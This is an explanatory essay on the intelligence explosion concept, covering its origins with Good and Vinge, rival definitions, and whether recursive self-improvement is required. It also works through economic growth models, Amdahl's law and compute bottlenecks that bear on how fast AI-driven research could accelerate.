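# What an Intelligence Explosion Requires, and Whether It Can Be Defined Without Self-Improving AI

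## Where the idea came from and how its definitions differ

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical, rapid rise in intelligence that reinforces itself and goes far beyond present human ability. In the usual version, people build an artificial intelligence (AI) that is better than they are at designing machines, that machine designs a better one, and the process repeats. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in the 1960s. Since the 1980s many writers have called it the "technological singularity", a term that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge introduced. Vinge's term also carried the idea that people who live before the event cannot foresee what comes after it. Using one term for both the rise in intelligence and the limit on foresight has caused a good deal of confusion.

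### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

The word "singularity" is older than Vinge's use of it. In mathematics it means a point where a function stops behaving regularly, as 1/x does at zero. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir of his friend, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about accelerating technological progress and the changes it was making to human life. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

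Ulam's remark is one sentence in a long memoir, and it supports less than later writers have claimed. He gives the gist of a conversation and does not say which of the two men used the word "singularity". In that sentence, he does not mention thinking machines or a loop in which intelligence improves itself, nor does he say that the future becomes unpredictable. In another wording in circulation, progress becomes "incomprehensibly rapid and complicated". Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, prints this as von Neumann's "alleged" definition. Nothing like it appears in Ulam's sentence, but it resembles a gloss on Ulam that Vinge put on his slides for a 2005 conference. At most, von Neumann was an early supporter of the general view that technological change accelerates.

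Good sketched the mechanism in a 1959 lecture at IBM, but the version usually quoted is from his paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines". Good wrote that this would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Danaylov's quotation, like many others, omits this condition. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. He wanted it built soon, and opened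 his paper by claiming that human survival depended on it.

Good's passage describes a process in the world, and whether the description is true doesn't depend on anyone trying to forecast the outcome. He did notice the problem of foresight in his abstract, where he remarks that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later machines and asks "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" But he treats this ignorance as a result of the process, limited to engineering principles, and not as part of the definition of an intelligence explosion.

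Vinge started from the other end. In a 1983 magazine piece that Danaylov quotes, he wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Ten years later Vinge (1993) set the idea out at length for a symposium that NASA sponsored. He expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also allowed more ways of getting there than Good had:

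- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users
- interfaces so close that a person with a computer counts as superhuman
- biological improvement of the human brain

Vinge's 1993 essay describes the same process as Good. Vinge argued that progress will be much faster when greater-than-human intelligence drives it, and that there is no reason why it should not include the creation of still more intelligent beings in still less time. He credited Good with having caught the essence of this "runaway". But the essay also describes a limit on what we can know about the future. The singularity is a point where "our old models must be discarded", and science-fiction writers, whose job is to imagine the far future, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge never quite decided which idea was central. He calls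 "the superhumanity" the essence of the Singularity early in the essay, but some pages later he gives its essence as "the intellectual runaway".

The word "singularity" fits the idea of a limit on prediction better than the idea of self-improvement. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, explained it with two analogies, neither of which involves a feedback loop. From mathematics he took the idea of a place where some regularity is lost, though not necessarily one where anything becomes infinite. From physics he took the idea of a place where the rules change and what lies beyond is less knowable than what came before.

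### Attempts to separate the meanings

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson sought a proper critical examination of the concept. According to his *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people, including Good, to comment on it. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them.

One of the thirteen was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who pointed out that the word "singularity" covered at least three separate things. He called them verticality (technological progress becomes extremely fast), superintelligence (someone creates minds far smarter than humans) and unpredictability (nobody can know beforehand what the world will be like afterwards). He asked whether, if the first two came true and the third did not, there would have been no singularity or one whose nature Vinge got wrong. He granted that this was a purely verbal question, but thought it worth settling so that people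 would stop talking past one another. He also thought it unfortunate that some had made unpredictability a defining feature.

Vinge replied by reducing his notion to two claims: superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome if technical progress continues for some years, and its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He now called verticality "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence, and said the prediction horizon was "part of" what he had wanted the word to convey. The runaway had been the essence of his concept in 1993, but by 1998 it was something that would probably accompany superintelligence. In *Singularity*, a message to the mailing list where the discussion continued, Hanson (1998) conceded that he had been wrong to assume Vinge had a concept specific enough to focus a debate.

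Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, divided the discussion more sharply in a 2007 essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported his work. He described three schools, each with a modest core claim and a bolder strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can date new technologies with fair precision | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
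| Event Horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the resulting future will differ in kind from the past | Only a mind at least as smart can know what a superhuman mind would do, so the future after its arrival is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence Explosion | If technology can make minds smarter, those minds can make better mind-improving technology, which closes a loop | Each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and superintelligence arrives in a rapid surge | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky himself |

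The "more than one" in the last row comes from nuclear physics, where a chain reaction grows only if each fission sets off more than one other. Likewise, a closed loop of improvements becomes an explosion only if each improvement leads on average to more than one other. If the average is 0.9, a first improvement yields about ten in all (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) and the process dies out. If the average is 1.1, the growth continues until something outside the loop stops it.

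Yudkowsky's main point was that the three core claims support each other, while the three strong claims tend to contradict each other. If technological change accelerates, technology will be able to improve on human intelligence sooner. That improvement closes the loop that the third school describes, which keeps the acceleration going and makes the future stranger.

He illustrated the conflict with a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the long trend toward more transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. Under the strong Event Horizon claim, this can't be done because the forecaster is trying to outguess a superhuman mind. The forecast also fails under the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, because progress would by then be running at the speed of transistors rather than human neurons and would have outpaced the old curve.

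Yudkowsky did not work through the remaining pair, Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion, which matters most for defining the term. The strong Intelligence Explosion claim is a forecast that, after smarter-than-human minds appear, intelligence will rise quickly and reach superintelligence before it runs into physical limits. No one can justify that forecast if the period is absolutely unpredictable. The two claims are compatible if "absolutely" is dropped, since a person can expect fast growth without knowing what the resulting minds will do. But the unpredictability is then only partial, and a definition based on it has to specify which things become unpredictable and by how much.

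Yudkowsky also held that the Event Horizon thesis is the original meaning of "Singularity", since Vinge coined the term. Danaylov disagrees and places Vinge equally in the Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion schools. Vinge's 1983 passage supports Yudkowsky's reading, though his 1993 essay supports Danaylov's. The origin and meaning of "intelligence explosion" are less disputed. Good coined the phrase and used it for the process. According to Danaylov, Good never used the word "singularity".

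Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compiled the longest of these lists. His paper *An overview of models of technological singularity* gives nine meanings found in the literature. Four have already been covered here, namely accelerating change, the intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence, and the prediction horizon. A fifth, self-improving technology, is broader than Good's idea because it requires only that better technology speeds up the development of technology. A phase transition is a shift to a new form of organization, such as posthuman or artificial minds succeeding humanity. In a complexity disaster, growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes. The inflexion point is the moment when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow. The last meaning is infinite progress in a finite time. Sandberg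 says few people, if any, find this plausible, but critics assume from the word "singularity" that everybody is defending it.

Like Bostrom and Yudkowsky before him, Sandberg thought that three groups of definitions mattered most: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. He added that people using the same label may still disagree about scale (one small group pulling ahead, or the whole economy) and speed (anywhere from computer timescales to historical ones).

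The prediction horizon differs from the other eight items on Sandberg's list because it depends on who is forecasting, what they are trying to forecast and how good their methods are. Two forecasters could face the same future and have different horizons, whereas whether an inflexion point or an intelligence explosion happens doesn't depend on the observer.

### The two definitions and the terms they use

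Two definitions cover most of what matters in these lists. Under the *growth definition*, an intelligence explosion is a feedback process in which gains in intelligence speed up further gains. Good's passage is the classic statement of it. Under the *horizon definition*, the event is the future becoming unforeseeable, or foreseeable over ever shorter spans. Vinge's wall is the abrupt form. He also describes the gradual form in his essay, where he remarks that writers could once set their fantasies millions of years ahead and now met the unknowable "soon".

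*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches humans across roughly the whole range of intellectual tasks. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines *superintelligence* as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and leaves open whether it runs on a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. Good's ultraintelligent machine would meet this definition, but an AGI would not necessarily do so.

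*Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which AI helps make better AI, which then helps more. This could be a single program rewriting its own code, or a laboratory whose AI models write the software and run the experiments for the next generation of models. *Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train AI (fit it to data), run it and carry out experiments. It matters to recursive self-improvement because ideas for better AI usually need testing, which takes chips and time.

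The growth definition does not mention AI. Yudkowsky illustrates the loop with people who have brain–computer interfaces and use their improved minds to design better interfaces, and three of Vinge's four routes involve something other than a stand-alone machine. Recursive self-improvement is one way to satisfy the growth definition. Whether it is the only way that could work fast enough is an empirical question.

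For the growth definition to describe a real event, somebody or something has to do the improving, returns have to be high enough to sustain the gains, and cycles have to be short enough for the growth to look sudden to people living through it. The horizon definition could replace the growth definition, and avoid the need to settle those matters first, only if it picked out the same event. On the face of it, the two can pick out different events. A feedback process might follow a curve that forecasters predict quite well, and a world war could invalidate everyone's forecasts without any increase in intelligence.

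When he republished his survey, Sandberg (2013) noted in *Models of Technological Singularity* that hardly anyone had modeled how an intelligence explosion could occur, and that there were also few models of future predictability. The second gap surprised him less, since human experts are usually bad at long-term forecasting even without a singularity. This is a particular problem for the horizon definition, because nobody can tell that the future has become harder to predict without first measuring how far ahead people could predict before.

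## Whether one general AI has to improve itself

Good had in mind one machine that designs its own successor. In most current accounts of an intelligence explosion, many copies of an AI model work alongside people, data centers and chip factories, and no program has to rewrite itself. Whether this is still Good's process depends on which parts of his description his argument needs.

### The steps in Good's argument

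Good assumes that his machine far outdoes people at every intellectual activity and that designing machines is one of those activities. He concludes that it could design even better machines and that an intelligence explosion would follow.

The premises imply that the machine is a better designer than people are, but not that it can design something better than itself. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues that if people built the machine, it can be no better than the best machine people can design. Because it is a better designer than people, it can exceed that limit and so design a machine better than itself. This assumes that better machines are possible, and that a better designer can design better machines rather than just reach the same designs sooner.

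To get from better machines to an explosion, Good needs three more assumptions, none of which he states. One is that the step repeats, so that a first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good takes this for granted.

Repeated improvement isn't enough if the gains shrink too fast. Chalmers imagines a 10% increase in intelligence that yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on without end. Every machine is more intelligent than its maker, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%. To rule this out, he needs a proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers it the most crucial assumption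 in the argument. The thesis only has to hold until machines reach superintelligence, so if a hundred steps of some fixed size are enough, it can fail after the hundredth.

The remaining assumption is that nothing else blocks or delays the work. Turning a better design into a better machine takes chips, electricity and tests, and the people who own the chips may refuse to let them be used. Chalmers qualifies his premises with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops a system from using its capacity to create intelligent systems. His examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. He says a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the system never had the capacity, and that the choice matters little for his purposes.

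Shortages matter much more if an intelligence explosion has to be fast. Chalmers allows decades to get from just above human level to superintelligence, which leaves time for many shortages to end. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Under that definition, a wait for chips can determine whether one happens.

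### Skill at AI research is enough

In his first premise, Good assumes a machine that is superhuman at everything, but his argument depends only on its skill at designing machines. A system that excelled at AI research but was poor at diplomacy or poetry would work just as well.

Chalmers makes this precise with two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that a system with more of it is at least proportionately better at creating systems that have G. H is some ability that people care about and rises with G. If people can build a system with more G than they have themselves, then G explodes unless something prevents it, and so does H. In his example, G is programming ability and H is some specific reasoning ability. This version doesn't rely on general intelligence, so it avoids the objection that no such single quantity exists. He adds that the loop could in principle start with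 a system that is worse than people overall but can still design better systems, though he thinks it isn't obvious that such systems will exist.

A specialized AI may come before a general one for practical reasons. Chan and colleagues think that companies may well automate AI research before most other work, because it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and because AI companies have more data about their own work than about anyone else's. They also note that AI could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics long before it is superhuman in general.

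But a narrow start may lead to a narrow explosion. An explosion in G raises only the abilities that increase with G, and Chalmers thinks that whether an ability does so is a substantive question for each one. The capacity to do science seems to him more likely to increase with G than the capacity to be happy. Ord has a related worry about recent economic models of the loop. They often track the computational efficiency of AI, so they describe explosive growth in the amount of AI labor that a given stock of chips can supply, which he calls a "labour explosion". Much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and he warns that performance may plateau on tasks without such a check. A company could then have an enormous supply of AI labor but no system that outperforms people in every area.

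AI research may also be less narrow than it sounds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names two difficulties that tests of research engineering leave out. Researchers have to manage ambiguous goals, and they often wait a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved the model. A system that handled both well would need more than programming skill, but it still would not have to be general in Good's sense.

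### Whether the method extends past human level

Before a loop of this kind can run, somebody has to build a system that exceeds the human level in whatever skill drives the loop. Chalmers argues that this depends on how people reach human-level AI. They need what he calls an extendible method, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems.

Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but fails this test, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Emulating a human brain on a computer also fails, because past a certain point a more accurate emulation is no more intelligent. Emulations on fast hardware might still help people find a method that can be extended. Direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably pass, because people can usually improve a program, a learning algorithm or a selection procedure, and Chalmers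 sees no reason why improvement should stop at the human level.

So far machine learning has behaved like an extendible method. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance to roughly a third of the previous year's amount. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) Most of this gain comes from many small changes rather than breakthroughs.

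That record doesn't settle whether the method extends beyond people. Genewein and colleagues describe a possible "abstraction barrier". Current models learn from concepts people have already formed, and may be unable to form new ones from raw data. They doubt that a model trained only on pre-Newtonian science could have reasoned its way to general relativity. AI systems have since produced mathematics that no person had, including a proof that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. So they can do more than repeat what people know, although a new proof doesn't always need a new concept. If the barrier is real, a single system might stall near human level, but Genewein and colleagues think that a large group of such systems could still go far beyond that level.

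### What the "self" in self-improvement refers to

People use "self-improvement" for at least three different things. In the most literal sense, a program changes its own code or weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training. In a second sense, an AI builds a separate successor and stays unchanged itself. In the broadest sense, an organization of people, AI models and computers uses its current models to develop the next ones.

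Good wrote about machines designing their successors. Self-improvement at AI companies in 2026 was mostly organizational. According to Chan and colleagues, research staff at the leading companies delegate core tasks to teams of AI systems and have to step in when the systems fail.

Two of the 2026 papers define recursive self-improvement broadly enough to cover all of this. Ord includes cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where AI does all of it. The AI may edit its own files or build an entirely new system, and the gains may explode, multiply the speed of progress by a fixed factor, or fizzle out. Genewein and colleagues use "self" in a purely structural sense, meaning that the process of improvement feeds back into itself, whoever or whatever carries it out.

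Genewein and colleagues then sort the possible loops into three mechanisms, which they name after processes in human evolution.

- *Genetic* improvement changes the code and designs of AI systems, including their chips.
- *Memetic* improvement works through data. A proof, a software tool or a worked solution that one model produces can save effort for other models, or become training material for the next generation. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman play in chess and Go in this way while its design stayed fixed.
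- *Cooperative* improvement comes from the division of labor. Specialization frees resources, and the group reinvests them in growing and specializing further. Genewein and colleagues remark that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had had to farm, hunt or gather to survive.

They are unsure how much the cooperative kind will matter for AI, because groups of AI agents now gain mostly from working in parallel and often specialize only superficially. Still, much of the improvement on the list could happen without any program changing its own code. Memetic and cooperative loops don't require such changes, and a genetic loop can run through successors.

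Definitions this wide make recursive self-improvement a poor warning sign, because they include weak loops that don't necessarily lead to an explosion. Genewein and colleagues think such loops are already running, and cite automated searches for better network designs and AI help with chip design.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (July 2026) set a much stricter condition in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. They argue that a system must be able to represent and simulate itself for improvement to compound without human intervention. They start from von Neumann's work on machines that build copies of themselves. Von Neumann thought that below a critical size a machine can make only simpler machines, while above it construction "can become explosive", with each machine making others more capable than itself. This idea is far closer to Good's loop than the conversation that Ulam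 recalled. Von Neumann's design for a self-copying machine carries a full description of itself, which it follows as a building plan and also copies for its offspring.

Zhang and colleagues propose a similar threshold for AI. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can have access to its own source code. They use this theorem to construct a program that simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified version of itself. They also prove that any finite, self-contained program able to rewrite every part of itself in a directed way must contain a description of its whole working body and a means of reading it. They conjecture, for their formal model, that sustained recursive self-modification requires such a structure.

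Systems that try to improve alone offer some support for their view. In Self-Refine, a language model criticizes and revises its own answers, and the gains level off after a few rounds. The Gödel Agent rewrites the code that directs a language model but doesn't change the model itself. Ord expects that any fixed model that keeps redesigning only the software around it will similarly improve somewhat and then stall.

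The theorem is about self-contained programs, and an AI company is not one. It keeps complete copies of its models' code and weights, can run them as often as its computers allow, and can test each change on outside tasks. Neither its models nor an AI that builds a successor has to understand itself, since the builder needs a description of the machine it is building. People have similarly developed AI for decades without a usable blueprint of their own brains.

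Zhang and colleagues allow for this. They say the self-description has to cover whatever unit is improving, and that below the threshold, improvement may continue with outside support, though it may be partial or prone to decay. Their condition applies to an AI that improves alone, while the wider definitions also cover AI that improves with help, so they disagree with Ord and with Genewein and colleagues less than it first appears.

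Zhang and colleagues distinguish weak self-improvement, which raises performance within a fixed method, from strong self-improvement, which raises the capacity to improve. They say that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong kind. A company could reach it even if none of its models did so alone, provided that each new model makes the company faster at producing the next one.

### Software, chip technology and chip production

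If the improver can be an organization, it can also be much larger than one company. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper for the research organization Forethought, divides AI development into three loops.

- In the *software* loop, AI improves training algorithms, data and everything else about AI that isn't computing power.
- In the *chip technology* loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML, so that the same number of factories can supply better chips.
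- In the *chip production* loop, AI and robots build and run more chip factories, starting with mining the raw materials.

The delays differ greatly. Developers need about three months to train a new leading model, although they can make smaller improvements to an existing one much sooner. New chip technology takes many months to reach factories and yield a large stock of chips, and a new factory takes years to build. Davidson and colleagues expect software research to be automated first, then chip research, then chip production. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI companies can record how their own staff do it. Chip research often depends on specialists who work outside those companies and pass on their knowledge through apprenticeships. Chip production can't be automated until advanced robots are available.

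Three kinds of explosion are plausible because later loops add to earlier ones. The table gives Davidson and colleagues' estimates from March 2025. "Effective compute" is computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it.

| Explosion | Work that AI has to automate | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | about 50% | about 10^12 times |
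| AI-technology | AI research and chip research | about 75% | about 10^18 times |
| Full-stack | AI research, chip research, and building and running chip factories | about 90% | about 10^23 times, using energy captured on Earth |

Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough. The chances apply after full automation, leave out obstacles such as regulation and war, and depend on whether doubling the research input more than doubles the output. The full-stack figure is the highest because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in their design adds to that growth.

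An intelligence explosion could therefore still happen if the software loop is too weak to accelerate. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, software and chip research together are also too weak, and only the full stack accelerates. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and eventually becomes extremely fast. In another, a software explosion fades after roughly a thousandfold gain, and the wider explosions start slowly some time later. In both scenarios, significantly superhuman AI arrives only after long delays and a large industrial expansion.

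They expect the wider explosions to be less sudden, even though adding a loop can only speed things up, because a world that needs the wider loops is one where software alone was too weak. In such a world, the thing that improves itself would be closer to an industrial economy than to Good's machine, since it would include mines, power stations, Dutch makers of chip-printing machines and Taiwanese factories.

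### When a little human work holds up the rest

In any of these loops, AI may for a long time do most of the work but not all of it. Suppose AI does 90% of the work on a new model instantly, while the other 10% stays at human speed. A project that took 100 days would then take 10, so the total speed-up can't exceed tenfold, however fast the AI is.

Computer engineers know this arithmetic as Amdahl's law. If AI takes over a share p of the work and does it s times as fast as people did, the whole project goes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast.

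| Share of the work that AI does | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The shares are fractions of the time the work used to take. A company's figure for how much of its code AI writes can't be used directly in the formula, because writing code may have taken only a small part of that time.

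If the share stays at 90%, the feedback dies away. Raising the AI from 10 to 100 times human speed takes the whole project from 5.3 to 9.2 times its old pace, and another tenfold increase takes it only to 9.9. By then better AI hardly speeds up research any further, and the growth definition requires that it keep doing so. Chan and colleagues could still call this an intelligence explosion, because their definition is about how fast progress goes, and two years of advances would take less than three months.

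Each time the human share halves, the ceiling doubles, from 10 to 20 to 40. A runaway therefore needs each generation of AI to take over some of the work the previous one left to people. Chan and colleagues cite a model covering both software and hardware research in which fast enough automation can set off an explosion despite such bottlenecks. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

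The human share also depends on how people organize the work. Imagine that each advance takes 1,000 hours, of which senior researchers spend 100 judging the results of experiments, mostly on ideas that fail. If AI screens the ideas first and passes on only a fifth of them, the judging takes 20 hours. The ceiling on the speedup rises from 10 to 50 without anyone judging faster, if the screening keeps the good ideas. A laboratory could also put more people on the judging. Neither change would shorten a step that takes a fixed time and has to happen once per model, such as a long training run.

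Davidson and colleagues give a similar reply about the slowest parts of their three loops. Basic materials science, for example, can take a very long time to affect chips, but they think chip design and work on chip-making machines contribute more to progress. AI would speed up the quick parts first, and that progress could then help shorten the slow ones.

Computing power raises the same problem, and even a laboratory with no human staff would face it. Economists call two inputs complements if having more of one is of little use without more of the other, and substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether research labor and the compute used for experiments are complements or substitutes. They express the answer as an elasticity of substitution, σ, which is below 1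 for complements and above 1 for substitutes.

Suppose labor and compute both start at 1 with equal weight in the formula, and AI multiplies labor by 100 while compute stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, effective research effort rises only to 1.98, and no further increase in labor can raise it past 2. If σ is 2, effort rises to about 30 and keeps growing without limit as labor increases. Amdahl's law has the same form as the 0.5 case, but with unequal weights. When σ is below 1, a software-only explosion is possible only if new ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

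Better research might substitute for more chips, because good researchers can choose experiments more carefully, design them better and learn from small ones before running large ones. But this substitution may be limited, because someone eventually has to test an idea at close to full scale. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed, since small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, though researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales.

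Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and compute between 2014 and 2024, as compute became cheaper relative to wages. When they counted raw compute, their estimate was about 2.6, which means that labor and compute are strong substitutes. But experiments near the frontier need more compute as the leading models grow. When they instead counted how many such experiments the compute could run, their estimate was about −0.1. σ can't be negative in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labor achieves nothing without extra experiments.

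Neither figure deserves much weight. The sample has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For lack of better data, Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming a constant number of frontier experiments, and that it could make the lower estimate badly wrong.

Chan and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue for large speed-ups. They say AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were a tenth as many or a tenth as fast, so a much larger or faster workforce could speed it up substantially. The slowdown is hard to dispute, but it would also happen if labor and other research inputs were complements, in which case adding labor would help much less. In the case above with σ at 0.5, cutting labor to a tenth reduces research effort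 to 18% of its old level, while multiplying labor by ten raises it by only 82%.

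## When better AI outpaces the growing difficulty of research

Even if AI could do all the research labor, progress might slow down. Each improvement adds to the effort that goes into the next one, but the next one is usually harder to find. Economists have an equation that reduces the balance between these two effects to one number.

### The growth equation

Let A be some measure of how good AI is. In the simplest model, A grows at a rate that depends only on its present level:

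dA/dt = k × A^r

The constant k sets the overall pace. The returns exponent, r, describes how strongly the current level of AI affects the speed of further improvement.

If r is exactly 1, the rate is proportional to A, so growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same amount of time. If r is between 0 and 1, better AI still adds more per month, but each doubling takes longer than the last. At r = 1/2, A grows roughly with the square of time, and at r = 0 it grows linearly.

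If r is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. Exponential growth is a good model of bacteria in a dish until they run short of food, and an equation with r above 1 could likewise fit for a while and then fail. That period might be short, but A could rise by many orders of magnitude during it.

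### Where the exponent comes from

The economist Charles Jones proposed a model of research in 1995 that many recent papers on AI have adopted. In it, technology improves at the rate

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The other two symbols stand for two ways in which research disappoints.

- λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.8, twice as many researchers work only 1.74 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work or spend time coordinating.
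- β, which is above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate falls by about 29% each time A doubles.

With a fixed number of researchers, this model doesn't even produce exponential growth. Jones attributed the steady growth of the past to better technology supporting a larger population, which supplied more researchers.

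AI could supply researchers much faster. Let A now be the efficiency of AI, meaning the amount of research labor that one unit of compute can deliver. Total AI labor is then compute times efficiency, or L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^λ × A^(1−β) = (δ × C^λ) × A^(1 + λ − β)

If compute stays fixed, everything in the brackets is a constant, so this is the growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, which means that the labor gained from better AI, after allowing for duplication, more than makes up for the increase in difficulty.

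Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it. The table compares three cases, in months.

| Doubling | λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 (r = 1.3) | λ = 0.8, β = 0.8 (r = 1) | λ = 0.8, β = 1 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 9.7 | 12 | 13.8 |
| 5th | 5.2 | 12 | 20.9 |
| 10th | 1.8 | 12 | 41.8 |
| First ten together | 56 | 120 | 242 |

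With β at 0.5, each doubling takes about 19% less time than the last. The first ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold gain, take 56 months, and all later doublings, however many, would take only another 8, for a total of about 64 months. In practice this pattern would break down earlier, since the equation ignores the minimum time that a round of research and training takes.

If β is 1, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. The same thousandfold gain takes twenty years, and there is no intelligence explosion even though AI does all the research.

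### Experiments and the second meaning of r

Papers on this subject often use the letter r for a different quantity. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked in 2025 how many times AI software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. In Jones's model the answer is λ/β, which they call r. A separate name, the *returns ratio*, avoids confusion. The ratio is above 1 whenever the exponent is, so both give the same verdict on whether progress accelerates. They don't give the same speed. In the example with β at 0.5, the exponent is 1.3 and the returns ratio is 1.6. To convert one into the other, a reader also needs λ:

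exponent = 1 + λ × (1 − 1/ratio)

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, keep Eth and Davidson's definition but add the compute that researchers need for experiments. They assume an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between labor and compute, the borderline between complements and substitutes. Labor then has a weight, α, and λ × α replaces λ in the formulas above. Their central values of λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25 give a returns ratio of 1.2 but an exponent of only 1.05. Each doubling would therefore take about 3% less time than the last. Mistaking the returns ratio for the exponent would give 13%.

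The same change makes growth slow down instead of speeding up in the table's fast case. If labor has a weight of one half, λ × α is 0.4, which is less than the β of 0.5. The exponent drops from 1.3 to 0.9, and each doubling takes 7% longer than the one before.

Whitfill and Wu derive the condition for an explosion, which depends on how easily labor can replace compute. If labor can readily replace compute (σ above 1), λ must exceed β, as in the simple model. If σ equals 1, λ times labor's weight must exceed β. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Their two estimates of σ, 2.6 and −0.1, therefore lead to opposite conclusions.

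The estimates differ because one uses the price of compute and the other uses the price of an experiment near the frontier. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if it could replace staff. But models also grew, so the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share on experiments, as they would if staff could not do without them.

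Whitfill and Wu have better data for the estimate based on raw compute. But they note that if raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of the leading models to the calculation should not have changed the estimate, and it changed a great deal. They put the standard errors at about 0.7 and 0.4, allowing for errors in the data. Sampling error can't explain the gap between the two estimates, so the answer depends on which measure is right.

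### Estimates of the returns ratio

Researchers can estimate the returns ratio, λ/β, without knowing λ and β separately. If research effort and software quality both grow at steady rates, Jones's equation implies that λ/β equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. The ratio is above 1 if software quality doubles more than once for every doubling of research effort.

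Davidson and Houlden start from a finding by the research group Epoch AI that training efficiency in computer vision doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. They adjust this figure for an AI company whose research is fully automated and whose compute no longer grows.

| Adjustment | Returns ratio afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting figure from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
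| Improvements after the main training run add further gains | 4 |
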